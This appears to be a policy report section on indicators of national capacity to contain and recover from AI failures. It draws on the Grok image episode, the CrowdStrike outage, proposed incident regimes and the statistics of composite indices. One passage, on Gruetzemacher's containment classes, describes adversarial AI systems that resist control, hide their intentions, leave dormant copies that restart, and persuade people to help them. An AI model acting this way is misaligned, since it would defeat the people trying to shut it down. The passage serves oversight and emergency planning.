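| Britain | A court, at Ofcom's request | Breach of online safety duties | Depends on the court; interim orders are possible | Higher courts |
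| Britain | Ministers, in an emergency | Serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Immediate, but regulations lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them | Judicial review |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Violation of the rules on generative AI | No fixed time | Administrative review or a lawsuit, usually without suspending the order |

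Only the American entry for speed is based on an actual withdrawal of a frontier model. The others describe what the law allows, and powers that a government has never used may not work as expected.

### How governments responded to Grok

Several governments faced the same failure at once in January 2026. Since late December, people on the social network X had been using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, without their consent. The table gives the first formal step each of five governments announced, alongside HistorySaid's government effectiveness scores.

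| Country | Government effectiveness | First formal step | Direct effect on access to Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.10 | 14 January: California's attorney general opened an investigation | None |
| France | 1.05 | 2 January: ministers referred the images to prosecutors | None |
| United Kingdom | 1.02 | 5 January: Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself | None |
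| Indonesia | 0.76 | 10 January: the communications ministry blocked Grok | Blocked until 1 February |
| India | 0.59 | 2 January: the technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report on its response | None |

The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok and opened a formal investigation on 26 January. Malaysia restricted access to Grok on 11 January, after sending notices to the companies, and restored it on 23 January.

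We can't tell from this episode whether government effectiveness predicts containment. The rank correlation between government effectiveness scores and response speed is −0.46, so higher-scoring governments tended to respond more slowly, but it becomes +0.11 without the American entry, which is a state official. With five countries, only a perfect match between the two rankings, or a perfect reversal, would be statistically significant by the usual standard.

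It is also unclear which government, if any, stopped the harm. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Both changes followed pressure from many countries at once. Indonesia's block came after the first change and did not stop users abroad from altering images of Indonesian women.

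The differences probably reflect legal powers and political choices more than competence. Indonesia's ministry could block a service on its own, while Ofcom would have needed a court. Ofcom also said it could not investigate how xAI's separate Grok service created illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent took effect only on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the episode, according to 高. An evaluator could have found these gaps beforehand by asking each regulator which law it would use against a specific failure.

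### A response regime borrowed from other dangerous industries

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a three-phase plan for settling such questions in advance in the United States. Ortega, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, bases the plan on US rules for aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms.

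In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before it releases a frontier system. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. For example, the developer might claim that the system cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise attack a power station. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the document. If someone uses the system to attack a substation, the developer has to report it, even if the attack fails. This definition includes near misses, and staff don't have to debate during an emergency what counts as serious.

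In the rapid response phase, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, for example on a telephone line staffed day and night. Laboratories have the same deadline when an organism escapes, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on severity. If necessary, the agency then coordinates containment with companies and other parts of government.

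The last phase, "hardening defences", begins once the danger has passed. The agency can demand documents and access to the model to find the cause, then require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American regulators similarly stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant.

The definition gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests the agency could review each document and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The regime also covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have applied to the 2026 break-ins during internal tests.

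Ortega spells out the agency's powers to investigate and to change safeguards afterwards, but not a power to order a system offline, which is the larger gap for containment. In his worked example, criminals use an AI system to prepare an attack on an electricity grid. Ortega's plan works because the developer cooperates, blocking the criminals' access itself and calling the agency six hours after discovering the plot. The agency then warns the grid's operators and the police.

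Ortega's historical examples suggest that containment is faster when authorities are already in contact with the people who must act. In 2001, aviation officials closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. The authorities took 36 hours to evacuate the town nearest Chernobyl, and Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island accident. These are too few cases to generalise from, but air traffic controllers were already in contact with the pilots who had to obey, an advantage the authorities in the other two cases lacked. An AI agency would need similar contact with developers, cloud companies and major users.

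### When containment does more harm than the failure

Gruetzemacher plans for failures that cutting off one user, or even one model, would not contain. He distinguishes accidental losses of control, such as several AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, from adversarial ones, in which a system deliberately resists.

For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which work automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A circuit-breaker should also disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. Against an adversary, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Otherwise, a system could leave dormant copies on people's devices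 and restart when the restrictions end.

| Class of measure | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic off switches; checkpoints that need human approval | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems |
| 1: substantial restrictions | Shutdowns ordered by regulators; splitting up national networks | Cutting networks; denying the system computing power |
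| 2: emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Cutting power and industrial production |

The hospital failure would need only Class 0 measures if the developer could switch the agent off. The higher classes could do enormous damage. Gruetzemacher expects losing digital infrastructure for days could break supply chains, and cutting power could kill people on life support. He therefore suggests using each class only when the failure threatens about as much harm as the measures would cause.

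Under this rule, officials should act when p × B > K, where p is the probability that the alarm is real, B is the harm that containment would prevent and K is the harm it would cause. Suppose that disconnecting the agent would prevent 400 hospital-days of disruption and cause 50. Officials should then act if they are more than 12.5% sure that the alarm is real. If hospitals prepare well enough to halve the harm from disconnecting, the threshold falls to 6.25%, so officials can act sooner and on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about food supplies and power, arguing that leaders are more likely to order a drastic measure if they know that people can survive it.

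The classes are less useful as a plan for any single country. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are vague, and that no country could contain a widely distributed system without getting help from other countries or violating their sovereignty. He does not work out how governments would cooperate.

Others believe the most extreme incidents can't be managed at all. Gruetzemacher cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people would lose any conflict with a superintelligent system. Such a system would have strong reasons to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, and could foresee the plans made against it. On this view, the only useful response is not to build such a system.

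Gruetzemacher partly agrees, since his framework includes scenarios in which regaining control is impossible and a response plan is useless. But he thinks governments can make such scenarios less likely by relying on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorisation, and power stations could keep manual shutdown controls that no software can override. These ideas remain largely untested, and a system might still persuade people to help it. A good containment score would therefore be a poor reason to accept the risk of building a superintelligent system. It could still be some evidence of how well a society would contain ordinary failures, in which nothing is trying to outwit the responders.

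### What an evaluator could measure

Published plans are the easiest evidence to collect, but few cover containment. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held an exercise on AI security incidents with more than 50 experts from government and industry. In January 2025 it published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about such incidents, but the playbook doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model. China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI safety among the risks officials should watch.

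Four indicators would provide more direct evidence:

- **Time from request to compliance.** The clock should run from the official order until the last user loses access. For a fault that doubles daily, each six-hour delay increases the number of affected hospitals by about 19%. Real orders are rare, so a regulator could ask developers and cloud companies to disable a harmless test system in every region without warning.
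- **A contact who answers at any hour.** An evaluator could call the regulator, the main developers and the largest cloud companies at random times, and record how often someone with the authority to act comes to the phone within 15 minutes.
- **A tested plan.** The plan should name the official who gives the order, the law that official would use and the person who carries it out. The evaluator should also ask when staff last rehearsed it and whether they actually disconnected anything.
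- **The share of relevant computing under the country's jurisdiction.** If data centres at home handle 40% of the work that hospitals send to an AI agent, the government can order that part to stop without asking another country.

The last indicator, the share of an agent's computing done inside the country, is the easiest to misread. Even if an agent used by hospitals runs entirely abroad, a ministry that can reach every hospital could tell them all to disconnect. If each hospital runs its own copy, all the computing is in the country, but the ministry has to find hundreds of machines. An evaluator should therefore also measure the share of essential users that the government can contact within a few hours.

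To avoid rewarding reckless shutdowns, an index should also record how often officials withdrew an order because the alarm was false, whether they published their reasons, and how soon the company got an independent review. Nobody has yet shown that any of these indicators predicts better containment.

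## Indicators of the ability to recover from AI failures

Disconnecting the faulty AI agent stops the damage but leaves the hospitals with corrupted records. Engineers measure recovery by plotting performance over time, as a curve that drops when a disruption begins and climbs as people restore the service. The area between this curve and the normal level is the loss:

Loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from the start of the disruption to full restoration

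Here Q(t) is the percentage of normal service available at time t. If time is in days, a loss of 100 equals one full day without any service. The curve includes service that hospitals lose because officials shut the agent down.

Suppose one country loses 60% of its hospital services at once and restores them steadily over 2 days. On a graph of service over time, the loss is a triangle with an area of ½ × 60 × 2 = 60 percentage-point days. Another country loses only 20% but takes 10 days to recover steadily, so its total loss is larger, at ½ × 20 × 10 = 100. *Causal resilience curves* (2023) sorts the common measures of such curves into magnitude, duration, integral and rate. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) adds the share of normal service that a system delivered over a chosen period.

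| Measure | Loses 60%, recovers in 2 days | Loses 20%, recovers in 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest drop | 60 points | 20 points |
| Duration | 2 days | 10 days |
| Total loss | 60 | 100 |
| Speed of recovery | 30 points a day | 2 points a day |
| Share of normal service over 10 days | 94% | 90% |
| Share of normal service over 100 days | 99.4% | 99.0% |

The first country does better on everything except the deepest drop, which could matter most. The integral counts ten days at 90% of normal service the same as one day with none, even though a hospital at 90% postpones some operations and one at zero turns away emergencies. An index should therefore report the deepest drop alongside the total loss. The last two rows also show that choosing a longer period can make the countries look almost equal.

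A single curve describes one event. Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte point out in *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) that if a dike holds during a flood, the curve doesn't show how well the pumps behind the dike work, though they might determine the outcome of the next flood. They recommend comparing curves from several kinds of disruption before drawing conclusions about capacity.

### The CrowdStrike outage as a measured recovery

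CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices worldwide. By 25 July, more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors, the programs that run on customers' computers, were back online, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. Many organisations had the same fault at the same time and could use the same repair, so differences in how they recovered are unusually informative about their ability to recover.

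Airlines provide the clearest comparison. United cancelled just over 18% of its flights on the Friday of the update and just under 6% on the Sunday, while Delta cancelled more than 30% on three days in a row (The Dallas Morning News (2024)). If United's figure for Saturday was about halfway between the other two, its loss over three days was about 36 on the scale above. Delta's was more than 90. Webster (2024) reported that Delta returned to normal four full days after most other major carriers had nearly recovered. Delta blamed an internal system that processes changes to flights and crews, which left it unable to match planes with staff (Fortune (2024)). Counting repaired computers would have missed this problem, so Q(t) should measure the service people need, such as flights or operations.

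Bitkom's *Crowdstrike* (2024), a survey of 331 affected German firms, provides the best data on other industries. The 205 firms that the update hit directly took an average of two days to fix the problems fully. About 47% finished within a day, but 20% needed more than three days. Among firms that had to halt operations, including some affected only through a supplier or customer, the halt lasted ten hours on average. Restoration time could therefore be ten hours or two days, depending on whether it is measured until work resumes or until the last fault is fixed.

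Bitkom, an association of digital companies, says the survey is not representative. There also seem to be no comparable surveys from other countries, although the outage was close to an ideal test of whether high-scoring states recover faster. To run that test after the next outage, statistical offices would need to agree on the questions beforehand.

The outage is also a limited guide to an AI failure that corrupts data, because most records were intact once the computers restarted. In the German survey, 58% of the directly affected firms couldn't access some of their data, but only 7% lost any.

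### What public money can restore

Fiscal capacity, which researchers usually measure from tax data, helps a government pay for recovery. Revenue covers the immediate bills, and the ability to borrow covers any beyond that. With a contingency fund, ministers don't have to find money during the emergency. The payment system determines how soon the money reaches recipients, such as a clinic that has hired extra staff or a patient who has missed treatment.

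Natural disasters offer some evidence that a government's ability to spend affects recovery. *Understanding the Macroeconomic Effects of Natural Disasters* (2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, finds that government spending in advanced economies rises enough after a disaster to offset the fall in private investment, and economic growth is not significantly affected. In emerging and developing economies, spending rises less, growth falls, and the following year's recovery doesn't fully make up for the loss. Countries with little fiscal space, or room to spend and borrow safely, tend to suffer larger falls in growth.

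*How Do Governments Respond after Catastrophes?* found that countries that started with more government debt did not have larger declines in output. One possible explanation is that debt is a poor measure of how much more a government can borrow, since lenders allow some governments to owe far more than others. An index that subtracted points for debt could therefore mark down countries that can still borrow easily.

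Contingency funds are harder to size for AI failures than for storms because nobody knows how often serious AI failures will happen. Nishizawa, Roger and Zhang (2019) used the cost and frequency of severe disasters in Pacific island countries to calculate how much governments should save. For example, if a cyclone costs a government 10% of GDP once every 20 years, it needs to set aside about 0.5% of GDP a year.

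Comparable data on revenue and debt exist for most countries, but data on contingency funds are much scarcer. OECD's *Fiscal Resilience to Natural Disasters* compares how a limited set of countries manage the cost of disasters, including implicit commitments, which are payments people expect from the government although no law requires them. There seems to be no international dataset on how many days compensation takes to arrive. An evaluator could collect these figures from past floods or epidemics, but they would underestimate the delay if an AI failure disabled the benefits agency.

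An organization can have enough money to pay for a recovery and still be unable to restore a technical system. Delta's chief executive put the cost of the outage at $500 million (Fortune, 2024), so the airline had a strong reason to spend money on getting its planes flying sooner. But it needed a working crew system, which it couldn't buy over a weekend. In Germany, 74% of the directly affected firms fixed the problems entirely by themselves, and only 1% had help from public authorities. The work took an average of 422 hours of staff time, and 1,394 hours in firms with at least 2,000 employees. Governments can pay for engineers and spare equipment years in advance, but tax revenue as a share of GDP doesn't show whether they have done so.

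### Working without the failed system

Hospitals that can work without the AI agent lose less service when it fails and have more time to repair it safely. After the CrowdStrike update crashed 45,000 computers at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, staff kept care going by switching to paper, but had to bring the electronic records up to date once the computers worked again (Healthcare Brew).

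*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, recommends that infrastructure operators keep manual or older ways of working, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. Jackson warns that if operators redesign a service so that it can't function without AI, a failure will be extremely difficult to fix. Competition discourages operators from keeping fallbacks, because a hospital that stops paying for one looks more efficient until the AI system fails.

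Germany has recent data on fallbacks for cloud services, which include many AI tools. Bitkom's *Cloud-Ausfall würde fast jedes zweite Unternehmen lahmlegen* (2026) reports a representative survey of 603 firms with at least 20 employees. If the cloud failed, 9% would have to stop work immediately and 46% would have to stop sooner or later. Cloud users thought they could continue for 78 hours on average. These are the firms' own guesses, and having a plan was much more common than having an alternative:

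| Precaution against cloud failure | Share of German cloud users |
|---|---|
| Emergency and restart plan | 82% |
| Important data stored outside the cloud | 75% |
| Emergency operation with local systems | 66% |
| Redundant systems | 35% |
| A second cloud provider | 8% |

These firms would score 82% on an index that measured only whether they had plans, but 8% on one that measured whether they could switch provider. Plans are still useful. In the CrowdStrike survey, 64% of firms with an emergency plan said it had worked fairly or very well, although another 22% never used theirs.

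Dependence on suppliers is easy to underestimate because different products can share the same parts. Suppose three companies sell AI agents to 60%, 30% and 10% of a country's hospitals. A fault in the largest company's product affects 60%. If the two largest companies build their agents on the same underlying model, a fault in that model affects 90%. An evaluator would need to know the model and cloud provider behind each product, not only which company sold it.

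People also lose skills they no longer practise. A ward may have paper forms but no nurse who has used them for a full shift. An evaluator could ask what share of staff have worked without the system in the past year, or disconnect it during a drill and measure how many patients the ward can still treat. Mass General Brigham's executives say preparing for such downtime was one of the main lessons of 2024.

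Backups matter more when the failure corrupts data than when it only crashes computers. If an AI agent alters a hospital's records for five days before anyone notices, the last clean copy is five days old, and staff have to reconstruct everything since. If the hospital keeps copies for only three days, it has no clean copy. Slow detection therefore lengthens recovery as well as delaying it. The best indicators are how far back the copies go and how long the hospital took to restore a full copy in its latest test.

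### Who pays, and whether anyone learns

A company that supplies a faulty system may pay for very little of the damage. CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract with Delta capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. If they are right, CrowdStrike would owe less than 2% of the $500 million that Delta said it lost. Low caps leave customers with most of the cost and give suppliers less reason to test their updates carefully, but unlimited liability could drive small suppliers out of the market.

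Insurance can spread the losses from AI failures. Melecky and Raddatz found that natural disasters did less economic harm in countries where insurance was more common, and that government deficits in those countries didn't grow. But insurers have long experience of pricing the risk of natural disasters. Jackson compares AI to terrorism after 11 September 2001, when many people feared that insurers would stop covering a risk they couldn't estimate. A country's total spending on insurance could therefore be high even if most policies excluded AI failures.

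Recovery also includes finding the cause, so the repaired system doesn't fail the same way again. Ten days after the CrowdStrike outage, Germany's cybersecurity agency said it expected an in-depth technical analysis and was working on preventive measures with CrowdStrike and Microsoft (BSI, *After global IT outages*, 2024). An index should record whether independent investigators can demand the evidence themselves, as it should for audits of AI developers.

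Publishing lessons from failures is easier than adopting them. When Bitkom surveyed firms in August 2024, 22% had written or revised an emergency plan and 44% intended to. Only 16% had set up a way to work offline, and another 15% planned to. Surveying the same firms a year later would show how many had done what they intended.

| What to measure | Possible indicator | Comparable national data |
|---|---|---|
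| Fallback operation | Share of normal service during a drill without the AI system | None apparent |
| Dependence on suppliers | Largest share of essential services that one fault could stop | Little beyond general market shares |
| Human skill | Share of staff who practised without the system in the past year | None apparent |
| Backups | Time to restore a full, clean copy | Business surveys in some countries, mostly on whether backups exist |
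| Liability and insurance | Share of a realistic AI loss that suppliers and insurers would cover | Total insurance spending, but little on AI cover |
| Investigation | Share of recommendations carried out within a year | None apparent |

Most of these indicators would require new surveys or drills. Hospitals, banks and power companies already hold some of the information, so regulators could start by asking for it in a common format.

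### When the repair causes the outage

A series of outages in the United States in November 2026 showed how easily maintenance can disrupt a service. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the companies' and agencies' explanations. Microsoft's email and office tools failed on 11 November, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments on 16 November, and Apple blamed an internal update for problems the next day. The government said there was "zero" sign that the outages were connected or caused by attackers.

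AI had an indirect role in at least one case. It had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this was why a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline on 17 November. The NSA, however, described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, and nobody has tied the other large failures to flaws that AI found. The NSA case shows that hurried patching can disrupt a service, but one case can't show how often it does.

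More such cases seem likely. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) recalls that as Chicago's chief information officer he let other organisations try a patch first, in case it broke something. He argues that this is no longer safe, because attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days. The number of patches has also grown. Microsoft alone fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November. If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something, an organisation that installed 100 would have about a 10% chance of at least one breakdown, and one that installed 1,100 would have a 67% chance.

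An index that rewards fast patching should therefore also record how often patches cause outages and how quickly staff can undo them. Installing a patch on a few computers first would limit the damage from a bad one, but would leave the rest exposed a little longer. Rehearsals need similar care, because Goldstein's list of what went wrong that month includes a disaster-recovery test.

### Whether resilience decides who benefits from AI

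Jackson thinks recovery and other forms of resilience could determine which countries gain most from AI. He expects accidents to be a normal part of using it, so a country's net benefit is what it gains from AI minus the damage from its failures. He distinguishes a sprint to develop advanced AI from a marathon to accumulate these net benefits. A country that loses the sprint could still win the marathon if its failures do less damage.

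Jackson considers four futures, from one where AI's benefits far exceed the costs of failures to one where the costs are close to catastrophic. For the middle two, where costs are slightly below or slightly above benefits, he plots the results for the winner of the sprint and a runner-up that starts later with costs 5% lower. The runner-up overtakes the winner in both. Jackson calls the illustration notional and gives no figures for the benefits or costs, but the arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each country and the runner-up starts two years late.

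| Winner's yearly cost of failures | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Years until the runner-up is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 362 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 42 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

A 5% cost advantage decides the race only if failures consume nearly all of AI's benefits. If they consume half, the runner-up needs 42 years to catch up. In the last row, the runner-up leads from the start simply because it hasn't adopted AI yet, and a country that never adopted it would also be ahead of the winner. The advantage turns a yearly loss into a gain only if costs are between 100% and about 105% of benefits.

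That row also assumes that the winner's failures do no harm abroad, but Jackson expects damage to spread across borders in such a future. If the runner-up had costs of 51 a year while it waited, it would need about 21 years to overtake the winner.

For simplicity, Jackson also holds both countries' costs constant. In the third row, the runner-up starts 20 behind and gains 4.5 a year, so it must keep its advantage for more than four years to catch up. A winner that learned from its own accidents could erase that advantage before then. Jackson points out that the runner-up could also learn from those accidents without suffering them, and it might avoid the debts that the winner took on to develop the technology. But the 4.5 a year has to cover whatever the runner-up spends on fallbacks and drills. If early benefits help the winner build better AI, its lead could grow.

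Jackson's argument is more persuasive for countries that never joined the sprint to develop advanced AI. They can't prevent a foreign developer from releasing a faulty model, but they can decide whether their hospitals can work without it. A fallback is worthwhile if it costs less than the service it saves is worth, even if the country never overtakes anyone in AI development. A hospital can estimate this from a drill and its own records of past outages.

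## Combining the indicators and testing the result before a disaster

Suppose an evaluator tests two countries and scores each stage of their response from 0 to 1. The detection score is the share of simulated failures that the responsible agency learns of within a day. The containment score is the share of test orders that reach every user within six hours. The recovery score is the share of normal service that hospitals deliver without their AI agent during a drill. Country A is excellent at detection and poor at containment, while country B is mediocre at all three stages.

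| | Detection | Containment | Recovery | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Country B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, which for country A is ∛(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7) = ∛0.126 = 0.50. The minimum is the lowest score.

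### Which total fits a chain

The arithmetic mean ties the two countries because it lets A's strength in detection make up for its weakness in containment, even though detecting a fault doesn't stop it. If a response works only when all three stages work, and the scores are independent chances of success, the chance that the response works is their product, which is 12.6% for A and 21.6% for B. The geometric mean always ranks countries in the same order as the product, so it suits a response that depends on every stage. INFORM also combines its three components with a geometric mean.

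The minimum is stricter, and it suits cases where failure at any one step makes the whole response fail. If nobody can disconnect the agent, it will go on corrupting records as fast as engineers restore them, and A's recovery capacity, scored at 0.7, will help very little. But the minimum depends on a single score, which may be wrong. If B's three true scores are all 0.6 and each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, the lowest measured score will average about 0.52, so measurement error alone will tend to lower B's result.

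The choice of rule also affects what a government will try to improve. Under the arithmetic mean, A gains 0.03 by raising any score by 0.1. Under the geometric mean, it gains 0.07 by raising containment from 0.2 to 0.3, but less than 0.02 by raising detection from 0.9 to 1. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) makes the same general point, that multiplying scores gives countries more reason to improve what they do worst.

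Many uses of the indicators don't require a total, and a total can obscure large differences. The handbook illustrates this with an index of technological achievement on which Finland scores 74 and Japan 70, although Finland scores 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan scores 100 and 21. A minister can tell from separate scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 that containment needs work, but not from a combined score of 0.50. A funder choosing ten countries from a hundred may need one number. An AI developer deciding whether to relax a safeguard would do better to set a minimum score for each stage, so that a high score for detection can't make up for a country's inability to switch systems off.

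### Weights, missing scores and ranges

Giving each stage a third of the weight is also a choice, and the OECD handbook warns that equal weights can hide ignorance of causes and effects. In this example, the ranking depends on the weight given to containment. If detection and recovery split the remaining weight equally, A has the higher arithmetic mean when containment's weight is below one-third and the lower mean when it is above one-third.

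Nobody can yet estimate the right weights from experience. Gandhi and colleagues write that weighting is hard in resilience research partly because data on past shocks are sparse. Estimating the weights statistically, as Hanson and Sigman did for state capacity, would mostly show which indicators rise together. Experts could instead divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, though according to the handbook this works best with no more than 10 to 12 indicators. The most defensible approach is probably to publish separate weights for fast-growing and slow-growing failures, because the value of early detection depends heavily on how fast the damage grows.

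An index can also give one capacity more weight than another without anyone noticing. If it has six indicators for detection, three for containment and one for recovery, and each counts equally, detection gets 60% of the weight. This could easily happen in an index for AI, since existing indices have almost nothing on recovery.

Missing scores cause a different problem. Suppose country C scores 0.7 for detection and recovery but has no containment score because it has never tested a shutdown. If the evaluator fills the gap with an average score of 0.5, C's geometric mean is 0.63. If its true containment score is 0.1, the correct figure is 0.37. Most methods for filling gaps assume that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. Here it probably does, because a government that has never rehearsed a shutdown is likely to be bad at one. A government might also keep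 a good result secret. According to the handbook, no statistical test can detect this kind of pattern. The evaluator could instead publish a range for C's overall score, calculated from the worst and best plausible containment scores.

Even complete scores should be reported with ranges. If A's 0.2 for containment means that 2 out of 10 test orders succeeded, the 95% range for its true success rate is about 6% to 51%. For B, with 6 out of 10, the range is 31% to 83%. The two ranges overlap, and two equally capable countries would show a gap that large by chance about one time in six. An evaluator would need roughly 23 tests in each country to have a good chance of detecting a difference this large.

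Countries often bunch together in the middle of an index, where a tiny change in score can move a country many places. In 2017, changes to three data points raised China's score in *Doing Business*, the World Bank's annual index of business regulation, by nearly one point out of 100, and its rank improved by seven places (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*). The OECD handbook recommends recalculating the index many times with different indicators, weights and methods, and publishing the range of ranks that each country gets. A range such as "between 40th and 75th" attracts less attention than a single rank of 57th, but it describes the country's position more accurately.

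### How many countries a test would need

The obvious test of a finished measure is to wait for a serious AI failure and see whether countries with high scores coped better. The number of countries this requires depends on how strong the relationship is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh r)² + 3

Here r is the true correlation between scores and outcomes, and atanh is a standard function that makes the errors in a correlation easier to handle. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of finding a correlation where none exists. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a real correlation four times out of five.

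The Global Health Security Index had an absolute correlation of 0.39 with age-adjusted COVID-19 deaths. Detecting a correlation of that size requires data from about 50 countries. About 20 countries are enough to detect a correlation of 0.60, the figure for government effectiveness. Detecting a correlation of 0.20 would require 194, nearly every country in the world.

COVID-19 reached almost every country, but a faulty AI agent will affect only those that use it. If a failure hits a quarter of all countries, a study that needs 50 affected countries would have to score 200. Holding income constant usually shrinks the correlation, which raises the number of affected countries needed. If the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.25, the study would need about 125.

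Statistics cannot solve the problem for the countries that develop advanced AI, because only a few countries host frontier developers. Even a study of the six countries whose government effectiveness scores appeared earlier could reliably detect a correlation only if it was about 0.92 or higher, and no preparedness score has come close to that for any hazard.

Waiting for more failures would probably not help much. If a failure large enough to study happens every five years, three take 15 years, and the AI systems involved in the last may have little in common with those in the first. Stoto and colleagues argue that prediction is a reasonable test where causes and effects are stable, but much harder to apply in complex systems that keep changing. They prefer detailed studies of how particular responses worked. Researchers can learn from such studies why a shutdown order took nine hours, but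 not whether a score of 0.6 is better than 0.5. To use the scores, they need other tests that don't depend on a disaster.

### Whether exercises predict real performance

In an unannounced exercise, an evaluator might send a health ministry a realistic alarm on a random night and record how long officials take to verify it, who decides what to do, and whether the decision is right. Such exercises could produce dozens of results a year. They are useful for testing a measure only if people who do well in exercises also do well in emergencies.

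Medicine offers some of the most direct evidence, because examiners can watch the same person treat simulated and real patients. *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* (2022) found a correlation of 0.51 between physiotherapists' scores in the two settings. Candidates who passed the simulation had nearly eight times the odds of passing the real assessment, although the plausible range is 2.6 to 24. That is encouraging, but simulation scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in scores with real patients. Physiotherapists also do similar work every day, whereas an official may face one serious AI failure in a career.

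There is less evidence for tasks that depend on judgement under pressure. Weersink, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation versus real-world performance*, noted that little direct evidence supported using simulations to judge how doctors would perform when resuscitating patients in an emergency department. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* (2026) reviews research on whether simulation training improves care and finds only limited evidence of benefits to patients, mostly from small studies at single hospitals with short follow-ups.

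Emergency exercises are harder to study because a real emergency seldom follows soon after one. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020) examined a rare exception, in which health services had held exercises in the two months before a mass-casualty terrorist attack. Staff said the exercises had let them fix simple problems beforehand, so they could concentrate on supplying blood on the night of the attack. They thought this had saved lives. But the evidence is participants' recollections, and the study did not compare these services with hospitals that had held no exercises.

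Other results are less favourable. Countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa that had practised together said this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (2014). Yet participants gave exercises their lowest rating for identifying important gaps, which is what an evaluator would need them to do. The Global Health Security Index's crude indicator for exercising response plans barely predicted COVID-19 deaths.

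The studies give some reason to think that a scored test of a specific skill predicts performance of that skill, but much less reason to think that holding exercises indicates a country's capacity to respond. An AI exercise should therefore copy the physiotherapists' assessment as closely as possible, with standard tasks, a standard marking scheme and examiners from outside the organisation. It should also be unannounced, because officials who know the date can bring in their best people.

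### Forecasts recorded in advance

A forecast can test a measure even when few countries are involved. Before any failure, the evaluator records a statement such as "if a fault disables this agent, there is an 80% chance that country A will need more than three days to disconnect every hospital". After a failure, anyone can check the forecast. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If country A does need more than three days, the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, where lower is better. A forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. With separate forecasts for 200 hospitals, a single failure could provide a fairly good test, though hospitals that share a supplier would not be independent cases.

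Banks already do something similar on a large scale. In a stress test, supervisors and banks use models to project each bank's losses, revenues and expenses in a hypothetical crisis (Banque de France, 2025). The economy rarely follows the scenario exactly, so the projections can't be compared directly with actual losses. In *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017) instead used the scenarios and projected losses to work out how sensitive each bank was to changes in the economy. They then used real economic figures to calculate what each bank should have lost and compared that with what it did lose. The projections were good predictors.

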